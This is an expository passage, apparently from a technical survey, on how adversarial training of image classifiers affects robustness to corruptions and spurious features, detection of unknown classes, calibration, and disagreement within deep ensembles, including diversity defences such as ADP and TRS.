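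If this is right, a small ε should help with some corruptions and do little harm on others. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (2021) supports this. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adversarial training with a well-chosen ε improved both accuracy and calibration on corrupted images. The earlier disagreement may come partly from choosing ε to resist attacks rather than to handle corruptions.

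The same study explains why adversarial training did better than adding Gaussian noise to the training images. Networks trained on noise with a single standard deviation, σ, overfit to that value, which considerably lowered their accuracy on other corruptions. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an average distance of 5.54, with a standard deviation of only 0.07, so almost every noisy copy lies at about the same distance from its original. A network can therefore learn to handle images at that distance without becoming smooth at other distances.

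*On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* also proposes a way around the distance problem. Its second method limits changes by a learned measure of perceptual similarity, which compares the features a network extracts from each image, rather than by pixel distance. A slightly brightened photograph is far from the original in pixel values but looks nearly the same, so a perceptual limit can include it. This method improved on ordinary adversarial training, so the neighbourhood's shape matters as well as its size. Combining the method with augmentation such as AugMix brought further gains.

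Robust networks are often underconfident on familiar images, so when corruption lowers their accuracy, it can bring accuracy closer to confidence. Better calibration on corrupted images may therefore come from this underconfidence rather than from lower confidence in the predictions most likely to be wrong. Comparing networks after temperature scaling on clean images would separate the two explanations.

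### When small changes alter what a classifier relies on

Some shifts involve no unusual images. Suppose a classifier learns to tell waterbirds from land birds using a training set in which 95% of the waterbirds appear over water. If the test set shows half the waterbirds on land, each photograph still looks like something in the training set, but the background is no longer a reliable clue. Accuracy then depends on which features the classifier has learned to use, not on how far the images are from the training data.

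*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies this case for linear classifiers with two features. The core feature, like the bird's shape, always matches the label, while the spurious feature, like the background, matches it with probability ζ. Both are Gaussian, with a mean of +μ or −μ. A feature's separability, m, measures how easily the two groups can be told apart. For a one-dimensional feature with a variance of 1, m is μ².

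Their method replaces adversarial training with a two-stage version that is easier to analyse:

1. Train a classifier on clean data.
2. Use its gradient to perturb the training data.
3. Train a second classifier on the perturbed data and test it on clean data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

The central theorem describes the best linear classifier for the perturbed data. Its reliance on the spurious feature depends on a number c that satisfies

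c = tanh( ½ log(ζ/(1 − ζ)) − φ(c) ).

The first term in the brackets grows as the spurious correlation gets stronger. The second, φ(c), depends on the separability of the two features and on the size and direction of the attack. Without an attack, it equals c·m₁m₂/(m₁ + c²m₂), where m₁ belongs to the core feature and m₂ to the spurious one.

For example, let ζ = 0.95 and m₁ = m₂ = 1. With no attack, c is 0.76, so the classifier gives the background about three quarters of the weight it gives the bird. It is right 92% of the time when the background matches the label and 58% of the time when it does not, which averages to 75% on the balanced test set. A classifier that used only the bird would be right 84% of the time, whether or not the background matched the label.

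A simplified calculation using average feature values shows how an attack changes this. An attack limited to ε per coordinate shifts both features by ε away from the label. The core feature's average is μ₁, and the spurious feature's average is (2ζ − 1)μ₂ because the mismatched examples partly cancel the others. The feature that loses the larger share of its average becomes less useful to the second classifier. The table uses μ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the core feature always loses 10%.

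| ζ | μ₂ | Average spurious feature | Share lost to the attack | Reliance on the spurious feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.5 | 1.35 | 7% | rises |
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 14% | falls |
| 0.70 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 17% | falls |

This matches what Wang and colleagues found. Adversarial training with perturbations limited in each coordinate reduced accuracy on the balanced test set when the spurious correlation was strong and the spurious feature was easier to separate than the core feature. It could improve accuracy when the correlation was moderate, over a broad range of separabilities, and even when the correlation was strong if the core feature was easier to separate.

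Training against attacks of limited Euclidean length brought no consistent benefit. Such an attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight. The classifier gives the core feature more weight relative to its average value, because that feature is more reliable, so the attack removes a larger share of that value. In the corruption results, by contrast, training against Euclidean attacks did best. The two results concern different shifts, and a method that handles noisy photographs well could still learn to rely on backgrounds.

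Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern on synthetic data with two features, using both the two-stage method and standard adversarial training with a new attack at every step. They did not test photographs, deep networks or calibration, and they acknowledge that separability is hard to measure in real data. A small ε does not ensure a small or harmless effect on shifted data. Someone training on hospital scans where most of the sick patients' scans come from one ward's scanner should separately check accuracy on the cases that break this pattern, since adversarial training could raise or lower it.

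### Detecting unknown classes

The evidence on unknown classes is less favourable. Croce and colleagues used the confidence of CIFAR-10 networks to detect unknown images: photographs from CIFAR-100, house numbers and textures. Networks trained against attacks with a limited change to each pixel detected them less well than ordinary networks. Extra training data could improve detection for ordinary networks but did not help robust ones as much. Networks trained against attacks of limited Euclidean length generally did about as well as ordinary ones. One of them, by Augustin and colleagues, did better, but its training also optimised the detection of unknown images under attack. Like the remedy of Hein and colleagues, that method trains the network's behaviour away from the data.

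The most detailed comparison is in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026). It covers 56 networks with the same 50-layer architecture, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. The paper tests each network with 21 detectors. A detector computes a score from the network's outputs, internal features or gradients, and flags an image as unknown if the score falls below a threshold. The eight sets of unknown images range from classes that resemble ImageNet's to handwritten digits and synthetic images that imitate faults such as a broken sensor.

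Fifteen of the networks came from the same adversarial training procedure with different limits on how much the images could be altered, including a control with a limit of zero. The table gives results for most of them, in percent. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over all detectors and test sets. Limits per pixel value are on a scale of 0 to 255.

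| Training | Accuracy | ECE on familiar images | Unknown images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard baseline | 76.2 | 3.6 | 42.1 |
| Control, limit of zero | 75.9 | 3.5 | 42.3 |
| Euclidean limit 0.5 | 73.2 | 1.6 | 48.1 |
| Euclidean limit 1 | 70.5 | 3.4 | 51.6 |
| Euclidean limit 3 | 62.9 | 9.1 | 65.7 |
| Euclidean limit 5 | 56.2 | 12.7 | 71.3 |
| Limit per pixel value 0.5 | 73.8 | 1.2 | 48.4 |
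| Limit per pixel value 1 | 72.1 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| Limit per pixel value 2 | 69.1 | 4.8 | 59.0 |
| Limit per pixel value 4 | 63.9 | 8.9 | 65.5 |
| Limit per pixel value 8 | 54.6 | 13.3 | 73.2 |

None of the adversarially trained networks did better than the control. The share of accepted images was between 43% and 45% with the weakest attacks, which had Euclidean limits from 0.01 to 0.1, and rose steadily as the attacks got stronger. The average AUROC fell from 88.9% for the control to about 71% for the strongest attack.

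The default ε of the 2016 recipe is 2.55 on this pixel scale, between the rows for 2 and 4. At those limits, detectors accepted 59% to 66% of the unknown images. The recipe would probably do less damage, because it uses a one-step attack and keeps the clean images in the loss, while these networks were trained with PGD. Still, the damage at such small limits fits the square-root rule for large images.

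ECE on familiar images fell from 3.5% to between 1% and 2% under mild attacks, then rose to 13% under the strongest, probably because adversarial training first corrects a network's overconfidence and then makes it underconfident. A network can therefore become better calibrated on familiar images while getting worse at recognising unfamiliar ones, as it did at the limits of 0.5 in the table. Choosing ε by ECE on held-out familiar images would favour these settings.

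Among networks no more accurate than the baseline (76.19%), most of them adversarially trained, the more accurate ones tended to detect unknown classes better (Spearman rank correlation of 0.38). Among networks more accurate than the baseline, which used newer training methods, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.08). Krumpl and colleagues conclude that accuracy alone does not predict how well a network detects unknown classes.

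### Why detectors differ

The averages combine detectors with very different results. Below the baseline, detection depended steeply on accuracy for scores based on a network's confidence, but only modestly for those based on distances between internal features. Strong adversarial training thus seems to damage confidence more than the features. Krumpl and colleagues observe that it narrows the gaps between logits, which makes confidence on familiar images resemble confidence on unknown ones.

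Lower accuracy explains part of the damage. The simplest detector uses the largest predicted probability. Averaged over all 56 networks, its AUROC was 90.7% for telling unknown images from familiar ones that the network classified correctly, but only 67.7% for telling them from familiar ones that it misclassified. The AUROC fell less, from 89.1% to 84.0%, for a detector that measures the distance to the nearest training images in feature space.

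The overall AUROC is the average of these two values, weighted by the shares of correct and incorrect classifications. If the values stayed fixed while accuracy fell from 76% to 55%, the confidence detector's AUROC would drop from 85% to 80%, and the distance detector's from 88% to 87%. The average over all detectors fell by about 18 points between the control and the strongest attack, so the extra errors can't explain the whole drop. Narrower gaps between logits are one possible cause of the rest.

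A detector based on internal features may therefore work better than confidence or predictive entropy for someone who needs both robustness to attacks and detection of unknown classes. The best detector still depends on the network. The interaction between detector and network accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 7% for the detector alone and 10% for the network alone.

### What carries over to ensembles

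Nearly all of these results come from single networks, and only some of the conclusions extend to an average of several.

Far from the training data, the confidence of each ReLU network in an ensemble approaches 1 along almost any line outwards, so the ensemble's averaged prediction approaches the fraction of members that predict each class. If all five members of an ensemble predict "cat", its confidence in "cat" approaches 1. If three predict "cat" and two predict "dog", its confidence in "cat" approaches 0.6. Smoothing each member cannot prevent extreme confidence far from the data, but averaging can where the members disagree.

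An ensemble's NLL is never higher than the average of its members' NLLs, because the logarithm is concave. If two members give the true label probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their average NLL is 1.20, while the ensemble's is 0.69. So if adversarially trained members have low NLL on corrupted images, their ensemble will do at least as well as they do on average. It may still not beat an ordinary ensemble, which gained a lot from averaging in the tests by Ovadia and colleagues.

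Calibration carries over least from single networks to ensembles. The ImageNet networks with mild adversarial training had an expected calibration error below 2%, but averaging several of them would normally lower confidence and raise accuracy. The ensemble could easily be underconfident on familiar images, though it might be well calibrated on corrupted ones.

It is safe to infer that an ensemble will keep its members' low confidence on familiar images, because averaging their predictions cannot raise it. This makes it harder to use the ensemble's confidence to tell familiar images from images of unknown classes. However, confidence may fall further on unknown images than on familiar ones if the members disagree more about them. None of the 21 detectors could measure this, because each used only one network.

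Few studies have tested this directly on ensembles, and their results are mixed. In the original experiments, adversarial training slightly raised entropy on unfamiliar letters. In the comparison by Everett and colleagues, it improved detection of unfamiliar inputs when the familiar images were digits or clothing but hurt it when they were photographs. Adversarial training also hurt detection in the single-network results from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, so it is risky to assume that the early success on digits extends to photographs.

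## Whether adversarial training reduces disagreement between members

Members of an ensemble can disagree, which gives a sign of uncertainty that a single network lacks. On an unfamiliar photograph, this disagreement may be the only warning, since each member can be confident in its own prediction. Adversarial training makes every member's predictions smooth around the same training images, so it could also make the members more alike and reduce this disagreement.

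### Two ensembles with the same average

The earlier definition of disagreement, written here as I, splits the entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction into two parts:

H[p̄] = (1/M) Σₘ H[pₘ] + I, where p̄ = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ.

The first part is the average entropy of the members' predictions. The second, I, is also a mutual information. If we pick a member at random and draw a label from its predictive distribution, I measures how much the member's identity reveals about the label. It is zero only if all members output the same distribution.

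Suppose an ensemble has two members and two classes, cat and dog. The table compares the case where the members predict different classes with the case where neither member favors a class.

| Score | Cat probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 | Cat probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the ensemble | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy of the ensemble | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| NLL of the ensemble, for either label | 0.693 | 0.693 |
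| Average entropy of the members | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Disagreement | 0.368 | 0 |
| Variance between members, summed over classes | 0.32 | 0 |

The two ensembles differ only in the last three rows. Their Brier scores and ECE are also the same, because these too depend only on the averaged prediction. A study that reports only these scores can't show whether adversarial training has reduced disagreement between members while making each member less certain.

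The difference matters when choosing which photographs to label next. If the members give conflicting predictions, the training data probably don't determine the answer, and more labels could resolve the disagreement. If every member outputs 0.5, the photograph itself may be ambiguous.

Disagreement also determines how much averaging helps. Abe and colleagues show that the variance in the last row equals the improvement in the Brier score from averaging, if the score isn't divided by the number of classes. If the photograph shows a cat, the contradicting members have Brier scores of 0.02 and 1.62, an average of 0.82, while the ensemble scores 0.50. So if adversarial training improved the members' average score by 0.02 but also reduced their variance by 0.02, the ensemble would gain nothing. This may be one reason the benefit of adversarial training on house numbers shrank as the ensemble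 grew.

### Softer predictions can raise or lower disagreement

Adversarial training often makes predictions less confident, which by itself changes how much members disagree. The next table shows this effect for two pairs of members when every logit is halved.

| Members' cat probabilities | Disagreement | Cat probabilities with halved logits | Disagreement with halved logits |
|---|---|---|---|
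| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.368 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.131 |
| 0.998 and 0.881 | 0.038 | 0.953 and 0.731 | 0.050 |

Disagreement falls by almost two thirds in the first pair, whose members contradict each other, and rises slightly in the second, whose members agree. If the first pair's predictions were for an unfamiliar photograph and the second's for a familiar one, the gap in disagreement would shrink from 0.330 to 0.081, even though every member still predicts the same label as before. The earlier advice to bring ensembles to similar confidence before comparing them therefore applies to disagreement too.

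Halving the logits is only a rough model of adversarial training, because adversarial training changes some predictions much more than others. It also doesn't account for each member training on its own adversarial examples, which could help keep the members different.

*Deep Co-Training for Semi-Supervised Image Segmentation* (2019) uses adversarial examples to create differences between two networks that outline objects in images. When ε is small, however, the attacked images are nearly identical to the originals, and the term meant to create diversity acts like a penalty on differences between the networks' predictions. The networks train jointly, so the result does not carry over directly to members trained separately.

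### What researchers have measured

A direct test would be to train the same ensemble with and without FGSM examples and compare I on the same images. The two closest studies do not report this comparison.

Everett and colleagues used disagreement to detect unknown classes. FGSM training raised their detection score for some pairs of datasets and lowered it for others. The score depends only on how disagreement ranks the images, so it would stay the same if FGSM training halved disagreement on every image. Some of the disagreement also came from dropout within each network rather than from differences between networks.

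Wu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Ensemble Robustness by Adaptive Sampling in Dropout-Based Simultaneous Training*, measured how often members differ in ensembles trained for diversity rather than on adversarial examples. For three-member ensembles, they measured the share of test images that some members classify correctly and others do not. On CIFAR-100 it was 19% for an ordinary ensemble, 22% for one trained with an earlier diversity method and 26% for their own. This measure does not include confidence, so two members with cat probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 would count as differing as much as two with 0.99 and 0.01. When Wu and colleagues added adversarial training, they reported only accuracy under attack.

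These results leave open whether the 2016 recipe reduces disagreement. They do show that the way members train can change it considerably.

### Diversity among the wrong labels

Defending classifiers against attacks is another reason to want varied members. An adversarial example made on one network often transfers, meaning that it fools other networks too, so an ensemble of similar networks can fail as a whole. Several defences therefore train the members jointly and reward differences between them.

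Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, introduced one called adaptive diversity promoting (ADP) training. Making members differ on the true label would cost accuracy, so ADP makes them differ in how they divide the remaining probability among the wrong labels:

1. For each training image, take each member's probabilities for the wrong labels and rescale them to a vector of length 1.
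2. Compute the squared volume that these vectors span. It is 1 if they are all perpendicular and 0 if any two coincide.
3. Update the weights to lower the sum of the members' NLLs, minus α times the entropy of the averaged prediction, minus β times the logarithm of the squared volume.

With ten classes and three members, every member might assign a probability of 0.7 to "dog" for a photograph of a dog. The first member might then assign 0.1 each to car, frog and ship, the second 0.1 each to plane, truck and cat, and the third 0.1 each to the remaining three classes. The second and third members would contribute little to an attack that pushes the first towards "car".

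The disagreement in this example is 0.3 × log 3, or 0.33. This is nearly as high as the disagreement between the two members that contradicted each other about cat and dog, even though all three members here are right and the photograph is an ordinary training image. ADP therefore raises disagreement on familiar images, where a user who treats disagreement as a warning would want it to be low.

The entropy term also lowers confidence. Pang and colleagues' formula for the optimal predictions gives the true label a probability of about 0.59 on training images at their main setting (α = 2, three members, ten classes). The ensemble classified 93.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so it was badly underconfident if training came close to that optimum.

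On CIFAR-10, ADP made each member slightly less accurate but the ensemble slightly more accurate, lowering its error rate from 6.78% to 6.56%. Its results against attacks looked strong. Pang and colleagues also combined ADP with adversarial training, with ε between 0.01 and 0.05. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.04 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.4 | 6.6 |
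| ADP | 46.2 | 30.4 |
| FGSM examples | 39.3 | 24.2 |
| FGSM examples and ADP | 56.1 | 26.7 |
| PGD examples | 43.2 | 32.8 |
| PGD examples and ADP | 52.8 | 36.2 |

Pang and colleagues conclude that ADP and adversarial training complement each other. Their results with PGD examples support this. But adding FGSM examples to ADP lowered accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 26.7%, and also under the two other multi-step attacks in the comparison. The 2016 recipe also uses FGSM. These results are some evidence that one-step adversarial training and diversity training can work against each other. The large ε may be the cause, as in catastrophic overfitting.

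### Why dissimilar gradients are not enough

Another way to block transfer is to make the members' loss gradients point in different directions, so that the input change that most harms one member has little effect on the others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training* (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) added a penalty on aligned gradients to the training loss.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *TRS*, argue that making the members' gradients perpendicular works only if the members are also smooth. A gradient describes the slope of the loss surface at one point, and if the surface bends sharply, the slope a short distance away can be very different. Two members with perpendicular gradients at a photograph can therefore still have decision boundaries that are very close together just beyond it.

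Their theorem makes this precise for attacks that aim at a chosen wrong label. If ε is small enough for the denominator to be positive, the probability that an attack succeeds on both of two members is at most

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / ( ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + S)/2)) − βε² ).

ξ₁ and ξ₂ are the members' average losses on clean data, and ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either member gives the attacker's chosen label on a clean input. B is the largest length of either member's gradient, and β limits how fast the gradient can change as the input changes. S is the highest cosine between the two gradients at any input, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction at some input and 0 if the smallest angle between them is 90°. In this theorem, ε limits the Euclidean length of the attacker's change to the input.

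For example, let ξ₁ + ξ₂ = 0.2 and ℓ_min = 4. If εB and βε² are both 1.5, the denominator is negative even for members with perpendicular gradients (S = 0), so the theorem guarantees nothing about them. If both terms are halved, the theorem limits transfer to at most 11.4% of inputs when S = 1 and 10.2% when S = 0. In this example, the limit depends mostly on smoothness, and making the gradients less similar lowers it only slightly.

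The training method, Transferability Reduced Smooth (TRS), adds two terms to the loss for each pair of members. The first is the absolute cosine between their gradients. Yang and colleagues take the absolute value because minimizing the plain cosine would push the gradients in opposite directions, which would make the members contradict each other. The second is a gradient penalty like the one that approximates adversarial training, but computed at the point near the training image where PGD finds the steepest gradients.

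They compared TRS with earlier defences and with weaker versions of itself on CIFAR-10, using 50 steps of PGD where Pang and colleagues had used ten. DVERGE, another defence, uses a form of adversarial training to give each member different weaknesses. The figures are percent accuracy under attack.

| Training | FGSM, ε = 0.02 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 58.8 | 9.0 | 0.1 |
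| Kariyappa and Qureshi's method | 19.2 | 8.3 | 0.6 |
| DVERGE | 63.8 | 37.1 | 10.5 |
| Dissimilar gradients only | 56.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Dissimilar gradients, penalty at the image itself | 35.8 | 15.7 | 0.5 |
| TRS | 44.2 | 50.5 | 15.1 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the argument. Without a smoothness term, the ensemble with dissimilar gradients still classified 56% of images correctly under FGSM but none under PGD. Penalising steep gradients only at the training image helped much less than penalising them at the worst point nearby, which again suggests that smoothness only at the training data is not enough.

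ADP did far worse in this test than in the original one, where its accuracy under PGD was 48.4% at ε = 0.01 and 30.4% at ε = 0.02. Wu and colleagues later measured 39.0% at ε = 0.02, which is also far above 0.1%. These figures are not directly comparable because the studies used different networks and attack settings, but a defence that fails against one competent attack is not robust. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) examines ADP and, when discussing another multi-network defence, notes how such gaps can arise. Small improvements to an attack each add a few percentage points of success, and together they can bring an already low accuracy close to zero.

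Wu and colleagues also measured the gradients of three-member ensembles on CIFAR-10. The median sum of the cosines between members was 0.61 for ordinary training and 0.03 for ADP, so ADP made the gradients dissimilar. But the median total gradient length rose from 0.07 to 0.65, so the members became about nine times steeper. If TRS's argument is right, this steepness could explain why ADP failed against the stronger attack.

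Their own method gives each member a different set of preferred features by controlling which units dropout switches off in the last hidden layer. It was 45.9% accurate under PGD at ε = 0.02, higher than any defence in the TRS comparison. However, this figure may overstate its robustness, because its gradients were about two million times shorter than in the ordinary ensemble, and an attack that follows such tiny gradients may miss adversarial examples. The median sum of cosines between gradients, about 10⁻¹¹, may also be a numerical effect of their size, since even random directions in 3,072 dimensions have a typical cosine of about 0.02. The method also did well against attacks transferred from other networks, which suggests that some of its robustness is real.

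According to TRS's argument, the members of a deep ensemble can each be smooth and still have different gradients. The 2016 recipe smooths the members but trains them separately, so nothing in it keeps their gradients different. Adding a way to do that takes much more compute. Wu and colleagues timed one pass through CIFAR-10 for three networks at 54 seconds with ordinary training, 64 with ADP and 4,106 with TRS.

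### Different noise for each member

*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that varies the training noise instead of using gradient penalties. Five networks train on images with Gaussian noise, with a different noise level drawn for each network, between 0.5 and 1.5 times a base value. The networks learn from softened labels that a separate network produces.

The method comes with a guarantee. The ensemble classifies many noisy copies of an image, and if the most common label wins with probability P, no change with a Euclidean length below

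R = σΦ⁻¹(P)

can alter the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise at test time and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. If P is 0.9 and σ is 0.5, the radius R is 0.64. In practice, sampling gives a lower bound on P, so the guarantee holds only with high probability.

At the largest noise level on CIFAR-10, varying the noise between members raised the share of images classified correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least 1 from 15% to 20%, using the same voting rule. An earlier ensemble method with equal noise reached 16%. At the smallest noise level, varying the noise lowered accuracy from 79% to 76% when no guaranteed radius was required. Attacks built on one member succeeded across the ensemble 46% of the time, compared with 60% for the earlier method. The attack results are weaker evidence, because the attacks rely on gradients and the method adds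 noise at test time partly to obscure those gradients.

Sadig and colleagues therefore still treat diversity as a way to stop attacks from transferring. They compare their method with other noise-based defences rather than with ADP or TRS, and they leave the effect of softened labels on diversity and calibration to future work. Attacks can transfer less between members without the members disagreeing more on unfamiliar images. For example, two members can each resist attacks crafted against the other and still be equally confident that a house number is a cat.

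### What disagreement adds on shifted images

If disagreement contributes little to an ensemble's uncertainty estimates, losing some of it matters less. Abe and colleagues tested how much it contributes, using ensembles of five networks with ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. They compared familiar test images with shifted ones, including newly collected photographs of the same classes and artificially corrupted images.

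They split each ensemble's uncertainty as the entropy formula does, but use the quadratic measure 1 − Σp² instead of entropy. For the two contradicting members, the total of 0.50 splits into 0.18 from the members' own uncertainty and 0.32 from the variance between them.

As expected, variance was higher on shifted images. To test whether it was higher than the members' own uncertainty would predict, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain on average. The difference in variance shrank to a few percentage points at most, or was not statistically significant, in every combination they tested. Disagreement rose on shifted images because the members became less certain, so it gave hardly any evidence of a shift beyond that uncertainty.

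A second experiment compared an ensemble of four 18-layer networks with one wider network that had nearly the same Brier score. For each image, it measured how much the ensemble and the wider network each improved on a single small network. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on a new test set, so both mostly helped on the same images.

A third study used the fact that a network's accuracy on familiar images largely predicts its accuracy on shifted ones. The ensembles followed the same trend as single networks for accuracy, NLL and the Brier score. Their gain in accuracy on shifted images was only as large as their higher accuracy on familiar images would predict. Ensembles that mixed architectures also followed the trend.

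This weakens the worry about adversarial training, at least for distribution shift. If members still become less certain on shifted images, an ensemble can lose some disagreement and still give nearly as much warning of the shift. But this holds only if adversarial training preserves the link between disagreement and the members' own uncertainty, and the main experiments did not include adversarially trained ensembles. Abe and colleagues don't dismiss disagreement, which still measures the gain from averaging. They also point out that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward.

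The shifted images all showed known classes, so the experiments provide little evidence about unknown ones. Given a photograph of a house number, five animal classifiers could each be almost certain and still predict different animals. Their disagreement would then be the only warning. If adversarial training reduced disagreement, the loss would therefore do the most harm on unknown classes, where single adversarially trained networks already tend to do worse than ordinary ones.
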